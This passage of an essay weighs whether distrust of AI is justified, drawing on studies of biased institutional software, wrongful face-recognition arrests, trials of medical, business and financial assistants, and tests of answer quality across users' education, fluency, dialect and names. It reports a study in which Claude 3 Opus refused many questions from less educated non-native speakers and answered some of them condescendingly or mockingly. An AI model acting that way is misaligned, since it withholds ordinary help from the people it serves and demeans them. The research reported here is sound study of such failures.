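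When better evidence exists, the record still matters, but less. Suppose an independent audit finds no problem with a hospital's new software, and that such audits detect 80 percent of the systems that treat a patient's group badly and wrongly flag 10 percent of the others. If 40 percent of comparable systems have treated a patient's group badly, the probability that the new software does too is about 13 percent after the clean audit. For a patient whose group has been treated badly by 5 percent of comparable systems, it is about 1 percent.

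Both patients have reasoned correctly from the same audit. The first is right to remain more worried than the second, but she should be much less worried than before. If she still puts the chance of bad treatment at 40 percent, she is ignoring good evidence, unless she has reason to doubt the auditors. Knowles and colleagues think many people have such a reason, because experts set the standards and other experts check them, in terms the public cannot evaluate.

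### What AI has done to people so far

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence. It studied commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The software was typical of tools affecting millions of patients. At any given risk score from the software, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

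The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost and used that prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, so the software scored Black patients too low. Software like this could predict costs accurately for both groups and still direct help to patients who needed it less.

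This case supports judging a hospital's software by the hospital's record better than any analogy could, because past neglect was part of the data. A Black patient who thought her hospital had given people like her too little care, and that its software would probably do the same, would have been right. But the study is seven years old and describes one type of product, so it is better evidence of how health systems can go wrong in choosing software than of what any particular hospital uses in 2026.

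Welfare agencies have done similar harm. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated system in Indiana that cut off thousands of people who were entitled to benefits and told them by email that they had failed to cooperate. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting childcare benefit fraud relied on questionable risk indicators. Families who had done nothing wrong fell into debt, and some lost their children.

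*Humble Machines* traces such harms to how institutions weigh two kinds of error. An agency loses money when it pays a fraudster, but when it wrongly rejects an honest applicant, most of the harm falls on her. Suppose the agency counts paying a fraudster as nine times worse than rejecting an honest person. It will then minimise its own expected losses by paying only people who are at least 90 percent likely to be honest, so it will reject someone who is 80 percent likely to be. If it counted the two errors equally, it would pay anyone above 50 percent. The strict threshold is hardest on people with unusual lives or thin records, because software has less evidence that they are honest. Knowles, Richards and colleagues propose that much of the public distrusts AI because it fears being wrongly marked as untrustworthy. They do not test this new theory with a survey or experiment.

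The most recent cases involve police use of face recognition. In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The Florida man is suing several police agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the match alone as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

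Courts have begun to address arrests based on facial recognition. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to continue but has not decided whether the detective acted unlawfully. Another facial recognition lawsuit, against police in Reno, Nevada, may depend on how well the department trained its officers, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026).

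According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police already had a policy of treating face-recognition matches only as leads. If so, a sensible written rule did not protect him. This supports Knowles and colleagues' doubts about judging an institution by its compliance procedures. The new ruling may be more effective than the policy, because an officer who ignores it could be personally liable.

A dozen or so known arrests show that the harm is real and severe. They don't show how likely it is, because that depends on how many searches police run and how many mistakes never become public. They also don't show which groups are most at risk. Paaßen and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that the accuracy of commercial face-analysis software varied by gender and skin colour. That software classified faces by gender, whereas police software matches a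 face to a name, so the study is only indirect evidence about arrests.

### From AI used on people to an assistant they consult

In all of these cases an institution used software on people who had not chosen it. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a letter from the benefits office, by contrast, picks the question, sees the answer and can ignore it. In Luhmann's terms, she is taking a risk rather than facing a danger. The company that runs the assistant also has no budget to protect by turning her down, though it has other conflicts of interest. Face-recognition arrests are therefore poor evidence about whether the assistant will explain her letter correctly. Knowles and colleagues themselves say their case is clearest for socially applied AI.

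She also depends less on anyone's record, because she can check some of the assistant's answers herself. If it gives a deadline for appealing, she can look for the same date in the letter. Checking works less well for a medical question she couldn't judge herself, and she has no way to check what the company does with her messages.

Defenders of the inference can reply that assistants are connected in several ways to the institutions that did the harm, starting with data. People tell assistants about their health, debts, sexuality or immigration status to get useful help, and a company that stores these conversations could lose them or hand them over. Ashwin and colleagues call privacy the foundation of AI that serves transgender people well, because transgender people face more violence and more threats online.

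Personal information also tends to be used for more than its original purpose. *Humble Machines* notes that a low credit score can raise a person's car insurance premium and make it harder to rent a flat or get a job. With an assistant, though, the danger depends on what a user types, so she might reasonably refuse to mention her immigration status and still ask how to appeal a parking fine.

Some assistants also come from companies with poor records of their own. Ashwin and colleagues list three failures: Google software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, Amazon's face recognition matched several members of the Congressional Black Caucus with criminals in 2018, and Facebook software labelled videos of Black men as "primates" in 2021. Google now makes the assistant Gemini, and Facebook's owner, Meta, also has one. These failures are evidence that the companies did not test their products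 well enough on Black people before releasing them, so it is fair to ask whether they do now. They are much weaker evidence of how accurately a current chatbot answers written questions, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no part in them.

Institutional use is the strongest of these connections. Paaßen and colleagues observe that organisations use language models far beyond the purposes developers trained them for, and that workplace rules or welfare applications can force people to accept the results of software they distrust. If a hospital replaces its telephone line with a chatbot, or a welfare office screens claims with one, people can no longer simply decline to use it. The institution also decides what the chatbot is for. The hospital's or welfare office's record is then relevant again, even if people freely consult the same underlying model at home.

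These connections give some people good reason to distrust the companies, to be careful about what they disclose, and to be wary when an institution puts a chatbot between them and something they need. They give much weaker reason to think an assistant's answers are wrong. Direct tests of how well assistants answer different groups of users are better evidence on that point.

### The objection to blanket distrust

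A person who distrusts everything called "AI" cannot tell good uses from bad ones. For example, someone with a blanket distrust of medical AI would have opposed the health-cost software and a corrected version of it equally, even though the corrected version would have directed far more help to Black patients.

*Humble Machines* suggests that people may develop such distrust through contempt, after automated systems have repeatedly misjudged them. Contempt is directed at the whole of its object rather than at particular faults, so they come to see all AI systems as a single threat and become less open to evidence that any of them has improved. On this account, their distrust begins with good reasons but can persist after those reasons no longer hold. It would then fail the test proposed in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, because repairing the system would not change their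 attitude.

Knowles and colleagues would answer that "I don't trust AI" is often a moral criticism of how powerful institutions use the technology, and a healthy check on them. This is a good defence of distrust as a political position, because people can campaign against police face recognition without assessing every product that uses AI. But the argument does not help someone decide whether to believe what an assistant tells her about her medication.

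Paaßen and colleagues defend a narrower kind of distrust, which they call healthy. It concerns a particular use of AI in a particular setting, and a person can hold it while trusting the same system for other tasks. It must also rest on something the person does trust, such as her own experience, her training or news reports of discrimination, and that basis must have some connection to what the technology does. By this standard, distrusting all AI because of a few bad uses is not healthy.

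Blanket distrust can still be the best policy for someone who has no way to tell helpful uses of AI from harmful ones. Suppose she encounters ten uses, of which seven would each benefit her by 1 and three would each harm her by 4. Accepting them all would leave her worse off by 5, so she does better to refuse them all. If she could identify the three harmful ones, she could refuse only those and gain 7. If Grasswick is right, the institutions that denied her the means to identify them are partly responsible for the loss of that gain.

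## The case that distrust costs the people who hold it

Refusing an assistant's help hurts people when the assistant would have done better than whatever they do instead. A person may lose nothing by refusing if they can call a good lawyer or a family doctor, but may lose a lot if they have neither.

In the model from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, a person who refuses the assistant loses (p − a)(1 + β) per question on average, ignoring time and effort. Here p is the chance that the assistant is right, a is the chance that the person's alternative is right, and β is the loss from a mistake when a correct answer earns 1. Suppose two people refuse an assistant that is right 80 percent of the time, on questions where β is 3. The first asks a professional who is right 90 percent of the time, and gains 0.4 per question by refusing. The second relies on her own guesses, which are right half the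 time, and loses 1.2 per question. If β were 1, she would lose only 0.6. Higher stakes increase her loss from refusing because her guesses are wrong more often than the assistant is, even though people usually give high stakes as a reason for caution.

Some groups have far fewer alternatives to AI than others. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of 0.9 general practitioners per 10,000 people in Eastern Africa and 12.8 in Western Europe. In the United States, NORC found that people with low incomes trust AI's information less, and they are also less able to pay a professional instead. The argument that distrust harms the people who hold it is weaker for Black Americans, because they use chatbots at least as much as White Americans do.

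Unequal trust can be a problem of fairness. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, describes distrust as a barrier to adoption and discusses a "trust equity problem". If distrust keeps people from using AI, the benefits will go mainly to the groups that trust it, even if everyone has the same access. This argument assumes that using AI would benefit non-users and that distrust is what keeps them away. The second assumption is doubtful, since non-users in Pew's survey more often named lack of interest.

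### Whether underuse feeds itself

The loss could grow over time. In their work on the gender gap, Otis and colleagues warn that if women use generative AI less, developers will train later systems on data that under-represent women's preferences and needs. Those systems would then suit women less well, widening the gap in use and in economic opportunity.

They predicted this cycle but did not measure it. The prediction depends on developers learning from use, and on women needing something different enough that data from men would not supply it. A group with a smaller share of users may also still supply enough data. Jackson reports that women made up 42 percent of ChatGPT's website users and 31.2 percent of Claude's. Because hundreds of millions of people use these products, those shares still provide a great deal of data about women. The cycle is more plausible for a small group, such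 as speakers of a minority language, whose absence could leave a developer with almost nothing to learn from.

The gap in use between men and women has not widened the way it would under a strong cycle. According to Ethier, the researchers argue in their own update that the gap shrinks as people become familiar with the technology, but that social and institutional obstacles will stop it from closing by itself.

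More data from a neglected group may not be the remedy either. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a chatbot for Chinese hospitals, one designed with patients and health workers and the other given additional training on recorded local consultations. The first version did better at clinical decisions. Tao and colleagues warn that a model trained on conversations recorded in an overstretched health service can learn that service's shortcuts and biases. A developer can find out what a group needs by asking its members, without waiting for them to become heavy users.

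Even if the cycle is real, it gives an individual no reason to trust an assistant. One more user among hundreds of millions will not noticeably improve the system for herself, so this kind of underuse harms the group even though no single member makes a mistake by refusing to use the assistant.

### Medical advice

Medicine looks like the best case for the lost-benefit argument, because the questions are important and doctors are scarce. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person might consider.

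Bean and colleagues then randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model succeeded, in percent.

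| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

People using these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group was about as good at choosing what to do and clearly better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of AI users did so, about 47 percent of the control group did.

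The conversations show how the benefit was lost. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them closely and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

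For calibration, p in the reliance formula must therefore be the accuracy a person reaches after talking to the assistant, which can be far below the assistant's accuracy on its own. A participant who gave the assistant the whole scenario and copied its answer would have done better than the control group, but hardly anyone uses a chatbot that way. So a person who distrusted these models and looked up her symptoms on the health service's website lost nothing by it.

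The experiment has limits that favour the other side. Its participants could search the web and were familiar with a free health service, so someone with neither might have gained from using an assistant. Bean and colleagues collected the data in autumn 2024, and models have improved greatly since. But a more knowledgeable model will not fix this problem unless it is also better at asking for missing details and making clear which suggestion matters most.

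ChatGPT Health, a newer product, has also had trouble with emergencies. Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, describes a test in which it advised people to seek care within 24 to 48 hours in over half the cases that needed immediate care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers set up such tests affects how often a model appears to fail. Until someone settles that dispute, it seems sensible for anyone who can call an ambulance to refuse to let a chatbot decide whether chest pain can wait.

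Training may help people get more out of a chatbot. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces to consult a health chatbot with or without first watching video lessons of 30 seconds or less, on topics such as how to start and end a conversation. The lessons raised participants' awareness of their own health needs, as assessed from their conversations, from 2.34 to 2.95 out of five. People aged 40 and over gained twice as much as younger people, but rural participants gained less than urban ones. There were too few doctors to provide a comparison group with ordinary care, so every participant used the chatbot, and the trial doesn't show the value of the chatbot itself.

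The trial by Tao and colleagues, which did have a group without AI, included 2,069 patients and relatives at two hospitals in western China, over a third of whom had incomes under 2,000 yuan a month. Before seeing a specialist, some spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot that took their medical history and wrote a report for the doctor. Their consultations were 29 percent shorter than those of the group without AI (3.14 minutes against 4.41), and they rated communication with the doctor as easier (3.99 out of five against 3.44). Consultations were shorter for both men and women and at every level of education and income.

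A shorter appointment mainly benefits the hospital, though. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings. The specialists' report on patients in the comparison group contained only age and sex, so almost any history would have been an improvement. An easier consultation also may not improve patients' health. When researchers in Kenya gave an AI system to clinicians and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks, treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had it and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the AI but could easily have been due to chance, and *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* concludes that any benefit is probably modest.

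### Work and business

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from an office task. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina in late 2025. Each got an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, worked out the cause from several sources, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. The best performers earned about $18 in supermarket vouchers. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

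Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course outscored less educated people by 0.55 standard deviations. With AI, the gap shrank to 0.14, because the less educated group improved by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group by 0.83. If scores were normally distributed, a gain of 1.24 would take someone from the middle of the less educated group to about its 89th percentile. This fits the lost-benefit argument, since the people who did worse alone had more to gain from help.

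Cruces and colleagues also checked whether participants had just handed the work over, by having everyone answer questions about the same problem afterwards without the assistant. Those who had used it did no worse than the others, and the less educated did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations). Participants who relied heavily on the assistant and made little effort still produced good replies, but those who did much better afterwards had combined heavy use with sustained effort. That last comparison is not randomised, and people who make an effort may simply be better at such questions.

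Other workplace experiments have mostly found similar results. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average when they used AI. Novices improved by at least 30 percent, while the most experienced agents changed little. They also cite exceptions, including a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which experienced developers gained the most.

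An experiment with small businesses in Kenya is the most troubling exception, because the owners who were already struggling did worse. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 owners of businesses such as poultry farms, food stalls and computer shops. Half got unlimited use of a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got business training guides so that both groups received some attention, though almost nobody used the guides. The researchers tracked revenue and profits through four surveys over about two months.

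The assistant had no detectable effect on average. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing poorly before the experiment did nearly 10 percent worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better. The harm is better established, because only the result for low performers is statistically significant at the 5 percent level after correction for the number of comparisons.

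High-performing and low-performing owners asked similar questions, received similar advice and were equally likely to act on it, but they chose different suggestions from the nearly two dozen that the average owner received. Low performers were especially likely to pick generic ones, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which can lose money in the wrong business. High performers chose suggestions that fitted their situation, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or using a new detergent at a car wash.

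This explains much of the contrast with Argentina, where the assistant could help write the work that the researchers graded and the participant had all the relevant information at hand. The Kenyan owners had to judge which advice suited a business that the assistant knew only from their messages. An assistant can make up for a user's lack of writing skill by doing the writing, but when it offers a mixture of good and bad ideas, the user has to tell them apart.

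This result complicates the question of calibration. On average, a struggling owner who distrusted the assistant and ignored it would have been better off than one who took its advice, even though successful owners received much the same advice. Her low reliance would have been right because of what she was likely to do with the advice. The experiment used a model from 2023 and relied on self-reported earnings, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect today, but choosing among plausible suggestions is still difficult.

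### Financial advice

Professional financial advice is also expensive, and many people go without it. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) estimated what would happen if people followed an assistant's advice throughout working life and retirement. They first asked 1,000 American adults to write messages describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest. They then simulated people's lives with realistic wages, job losses, taxes and investment returns. For each simulated person at each age, they used a message from a respondent in a similar position and replaced its figures with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 gave advice, a second model turned it into numbers, and the simulated person followed it.

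Following the advice would move most respondents closer to what standard economic theory recommends. Many respondents of all ages had little saved, whereas virtually every simulated person had more than $10,000 by age 30. Nearly all the simulated people owned shares, mostly through diversified funds instead of individual companies or cryptocurrency, and reduced the proportion they held in shares after 45. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

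The advice also had faults. It relied on simple rules and round numbers, and it called for sharp spending cuts after a job loss even when people had enough savings to avoid them. It did not include rebalancing investments as markets moved. A more detailed message written by the researchers reduced some of these problems, including the excessive cuts.

This is a simulation, so it shows that the advice is mostly sound by the standards of the theory, not that anyone became richer by asking for it. Real people ignore advice, follow only the parts they like, or lack the money to save. The simulation also leaves out housing, insurance and debt management, which may matter more to someone with a low income than the choice of investment fund. People seeking financial advice could also fail to get the good answers a model is able to give, as Bean and colleagues found, or act on the wrong suggestions,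 as Otis and colleagues found.

### What a person who holds back would gain

We can't infer what non-users are missing from the average benefit to users, even if that benefit is measured well. Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 use an assistant and each is $100 a year better off. Of the other 40, 20 might have no task it would help with, 10 might choose bad suggestions and lose $50 each, and 10 might have nobody else to ask and gain $300 each. The non-users would then gain $62.50 on average by using it, less than the users did, but 10 of them are missing out on three times what any user gained.

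Participants in experiments may also differ from the people who hold back from using AI. Bean and colleagues recruited through an online platform and Cruces and colleagues through survey panels, so both samples were comfortable doing paid tasks on a computer. How well people ask also affects the advice they get. In the financial simulation, the model recommended higher saving rates in response to messages from people who had already used AI for financial guidance, which made average wealth at 60 about 5 percent higher than with other people's messages. The advice also varied somewhat with the gender of the person asking.

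None of these trials compared people who distrusted AI beforehand with people who did not. Bean and colleagues asked about trust only after the task, when the experience could already have changed it. The closest evidence is in the online appendix to the Kenyan experiment, where Otis and colleagues compared owners who had been using ChatGPT at least weekly with the 64 percent who had not. The assistant's effect did not differ significantly between these groups, or between men and women. But low use of ChatGPT in 2023 is a poor measure of distrust, and a sample of 640 could be too small to detect a moderate difference.

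A randomised encouragement trial would directly test whether distrust leaves people worse off. Researchers would measure people's trust and recruit those who distrust assistants. They would then encourage a random half to use one, for example with free access, a short lesson and weekly reminders, but anyone could refuse. They would compare outcomes that matter to the participants, such as benefits received, debts or correct decisions about when to see a doctor. The comparison has to include everyone in both halves, because the people who accept the encouragement are not a random selection.

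Suppose 50 percent of the encouraged half use an assistant, compared with 20 percent of the other half, and the encouraged half end the year $30 better off on average than the other half. The encouragement led 30 percent of people to use the assistant, so they gained an average of about $100 each (30 divided by 0.3). This holds only if the encouragement affects people's finances solely by getting them to use the assistant, and if it doesn't put off anyone who would otherwise have used it. A reminder to "ask about your bills" might also make people read their bills, so the comparison group should get the same reminder without the assistant. The Kenyan researchers gave out training guides for a similar reason.

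Such a trial could support either side. A result like the one for the struggling Kenyan businesses would mean distrust had been protecting people. Researchers could also split the results by what participants would otherwise have done, to test whether those with the worst alternatives gain most.

An encouragement trial can measure the benefit only for people whom encouragement persuades to use an assistant. The most distrustful may refuse whatever the researchers offer, so the trial would not show what they would have gained. Weak encouragement also makes a trial more expensive. If it raised use by 10 percentage points instead of 30, researchers would need about nine times as many participants for an equally precise estimate. Kenyan women's lower take-up of the offer of help with ChatGPT suggests that offering access alone may persuade too few of the people who may be losing out through distrust.

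## Whether AI assistants serve some groups worse

If an assistant answers one group's questions less accurately, that group should trust it less. Researchers test for this by putting the same question to a model many times and changing only a detail about the person asking, such as a name, a stated level of education or a dialect. There is fairly good evidence that assistants give worse answers to people who write less fluent English, and some evidence that they give worse answers to people with less education. Researchers have found little difference when only the user's race or gender changes, though one of the most important tests was too small to rule out a difference.

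### How a gap can arise

Language models learn from existing text, so they handle common ways of writing best. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Perplexity rose substantially when the researchers converted questions from standard American English into other dialects. It rose most for Singaporean English, which also had the largest loss of accuracy. This is consistent with models having been trained on too little text in these dialects, although converting a question can also make it harder for anyone to understand.

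After this first stage, developers train models further on people's ratings of their answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) suggests two ways this could harm less educated users, but tests neither. Raters who know little about a topic probably prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uninformed. The training may also discourage the model from answering people who might misunderstand.

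A model's answers can also depend on details it has about the user. People mention their age or job in passing, and some assistants store such details for later conversations. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether these details affect a model's knowledge or only its answers. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 questions designed to test common misconceptions, each time stating one of 18 user identities, such as "I am a senior citizen". They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is true.

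The probe was right 86 to 87 percent of the time whatever the identity, but the accuracy of the model's answers differed by up to 3.8 percent. The model had the same information for everyone but used it less well for some. Such a gap is easier to fix than one caused by missing data. When Zhang and colleagues automatically removed identity details irrelevant to the question, variation between identities fell by an average of 77 percent across four sets of questions and three models. Instructing the models to ignore identity worked less reliably and increased the variation in how well they refused dangerous requests.

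### Separating the question from the label

Changing a label while keeping the question fixed misses another source of unequal service, which is that groups ask different questions or ask them differently. Let Q(x, y) be the average quality of answers to questions written by group x, when the message describes the writer as a member of group y. The full gap between groups A and B is then

Q(A, A) − Q(B, B) = [Q(A, A) − Q(B, A)] + [Q(B, A) − Q(B, B)].

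The first bracket is the effect of what people write, and the second is the effect of the label. Most tests measure only the label effect. Both matter for calibration, because a user deciding whether to rely on an assistant needs to know how well it answers the questions she asks. The label effect matters more for judging the developer, because it means the model treats identical requests differently.

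Choukhmane and colleagues measured both parts in their study of financial advice. They randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the start of the 83 percent of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. They did the same for race, using messages that did not mention it. The table shows how much each factor changed the proportion of savings that GPT-5.2 recommended putting into diversified share funds, in percentage points.

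| Comparison | Effect of what people wrote | Effect of the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.96 | −0.54 | −1.50 |
| Black compared with White | +0.66 | +0.03 | +0.69 |
| Asian compared with White | −0.65 | −0.16 | −0.81 |

About two-thirds of the gap between women and men came from what they wrote. Men more often discussed stocks and investment strategies, while women more often mentioned debt and safe places for savings. The remaining third came from the gender label. The race labels had no detectable effect. For the label "I am Black", the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.4 points, so an effect as large as the gender label's is unlikely.

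Advice to hold fewer shares may suit a woman who has written that she worries about losing money, so it is not necessarily worse. The effect of the gender label is harder to defend, because the model seems to be guessing a woman's attitude to risk from her gender when it could ask her. But this effect is too small for any user to notice. When Choukhmane and colleagues submitted the same message five times, the recommended allocation to shares typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about 12 times the effect of the label.

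Small differences can still add up if people follow the advice for decades. Simulated people who followed advice given in response to women's messages had about $60,000 (4.1 percent) less at age 60 than those who followed advice given in response to men's. Choukhmane and colleagues did not separate how much of this gap came from the messages and how much from the labels. They also caution that developers train models to ignore obvious signals like "I am Black", so a name or a dialect might affect the advice even where the plain statement does not.

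### Education

The best-known evidence that AI assistants serve some groups worse is now mostly of historical interest, because developers have long since replaced the models tested. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3 on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 on common misconceptions. They placed a short biography of the user before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The models also answered every question with no biography, for comparison.

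On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. Results on the science questions were more mixed, and GPT-4's drops in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Overall, accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Among highly educated users, country of origin made little difference, except that Claude did worse for users from Iran.

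Claude also refused to answer almost 11 percent of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in about 44 percent of Claude's responses to less educated users. Some imitated broken English. In others, Claude told the user that the question seemed too technical for someone from a small village, though it answered the same question correctly for other people.

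A refusal is easier to notice than a wrong answer and usually does less harm, because the user knows she has to look elsewhere. A user can see that an assistant serves her badly when it talks down to her, but she may never find out that its answers are slightly less accurate. If the old Claude treated real users as it treated these invented ones, it gave less educated users a good reason to distrust it.

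The results may not apply to ordinary use, because few people give a biography before asking a science question. A language model wrote some of the biographies, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge were caricatures, and this may have exaggerated the results. But the set-up has become less artificial as more assistants remember what users have told them.

Newer models' accuracy still varies with the user's education, but not by much. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 and two smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of the six kinds of identity they varied, education affected factual accuracy most. Across all 18 identities, though, a model's accuracy on the misconception questions differed from its average by only 0.9 to 1.5 points. This measure ignores direction, so it shows that some users got worse answers but not whether they were the less educated ones.

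The financial study provides a different kind of evidence because it used messages from real people. Respondents who made at least one mistake on a five-question financial literacy test received advice that, if followed, led to 4.1 percent less wealth at 60 than the advice given to those who made none. This was mainly because the model recommended that they put a smaller share of their savings in the stock market. The model was not given the test results, so the difference must come from what people wrote, and a test with fixed questions would have missed it.

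### Fluency and dialect

The most recent evidence concerns fluency. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, September 2026) tested 34 open-weight models on 190,911 versions of real requests for writing help. The versions differed in fluency, which let the researchers separate mechanical errors from weaknesses in vocabulary, organisation and coherence. The models did not copy a request's misspellings into their answers, but they did imitate its vocabulary and style. The overall quality of answers also differed substantially between the least and the most fluent requests.

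Copying a user's limited vocabulary is an especially unfortunate fault when the user wants help with writing. A person who asks for a covering letter because her English is weak needs a letter that is better written than her request. If the assistant copies her vocabulary, she gets a worse letter than a fluent applicant would, and she is less able to see what is wrong with it. Simpler language could be welcome in an explanation of a medical condition, but it is hard to see how it would help in a job application.

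Spelling mistakes may matter more for questions with right and wrong answers. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted standard English into eight varieties typical of second-language speakers and added typing errors at three levels of severity. The combination generally reduced model performance more than either change did alone. Users often write in second-language English and make typos too, so a developer who tests a model only on clean, standard English is likely to overestimate how well it serves them.

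Dialects spoken by native speakers can also lower accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases* reports that models did worse on average when multiple-choice questions were in dialects other than standard American English. The biggest losses were on questions a model had answered correctly in standard English. When these were put into African American or Singaporean English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points in a set of yes-or-no questions and 7 to 20 points in a set of exam questions.

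Those figures probably overstate the harm, because some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40, getting 10 right. If rewording the questions makes it guess again, it will lose about 7.5 of those 10 lucky answers. Its accuracy on the 70 questions it first got right will then fall by about 11 points, even if the dialect itself does no harm. Comparing accuracy on the full set of questions avoids this problem, and the models still did worse in dialect. But they included small or older models such as Gemma 2B and GPT-4o mini, and Gemma generally had the largest losses.

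The average gap between Black and White users would be smaller than the gap between messages written in African American English and in standard English. Many Black Americans don't speak African American English, and many who do will type to an assistant in standard English.

How models write in a dialect is a separate problem from how well they serve its speakers. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) prompted three models to write in the dialect and found that they reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. These stereotypes could reasonably offend a user and lower her opinion of the developer, but they are not evidence that the models would give her wrong answers about, for example, her lease.

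### Names

The largest test of whether answer quality varies with a user's race or gender found almost no difference. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, replayed real ChatGPT requests with different names stored in the assistant's memory. The names suggested a man or a woman, and someone Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. A language model compared the answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, and there were no statistically significant differences between the groups. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15 percent of that user's chats.

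Eloundou and colleagues also looked for harmful stereotypes. In one example, a user asks for five simple projects for "ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Nearly all the suggestions were for engineering when the user's name was Anthony, but only about half were when it was Ashley.

A single pair of answers cannot reveal this kind of bias, because answers vary by chance. If both names got engineering half the time and teaching half the time, a quarter of pairs would still match the stereotype (teaching for Ashley, engineering for Anthony), and another quarter would show the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of opposite pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones, which gives a score of zero if the name makes no difference. If Ashley gets teaching projects 50 percent of the time and Anthony 5 percent, stereotyped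 pairs occur 47.5 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.95) and opposite pairs 2.5 percent (0.5 × 0.05), for a score of 0.45.

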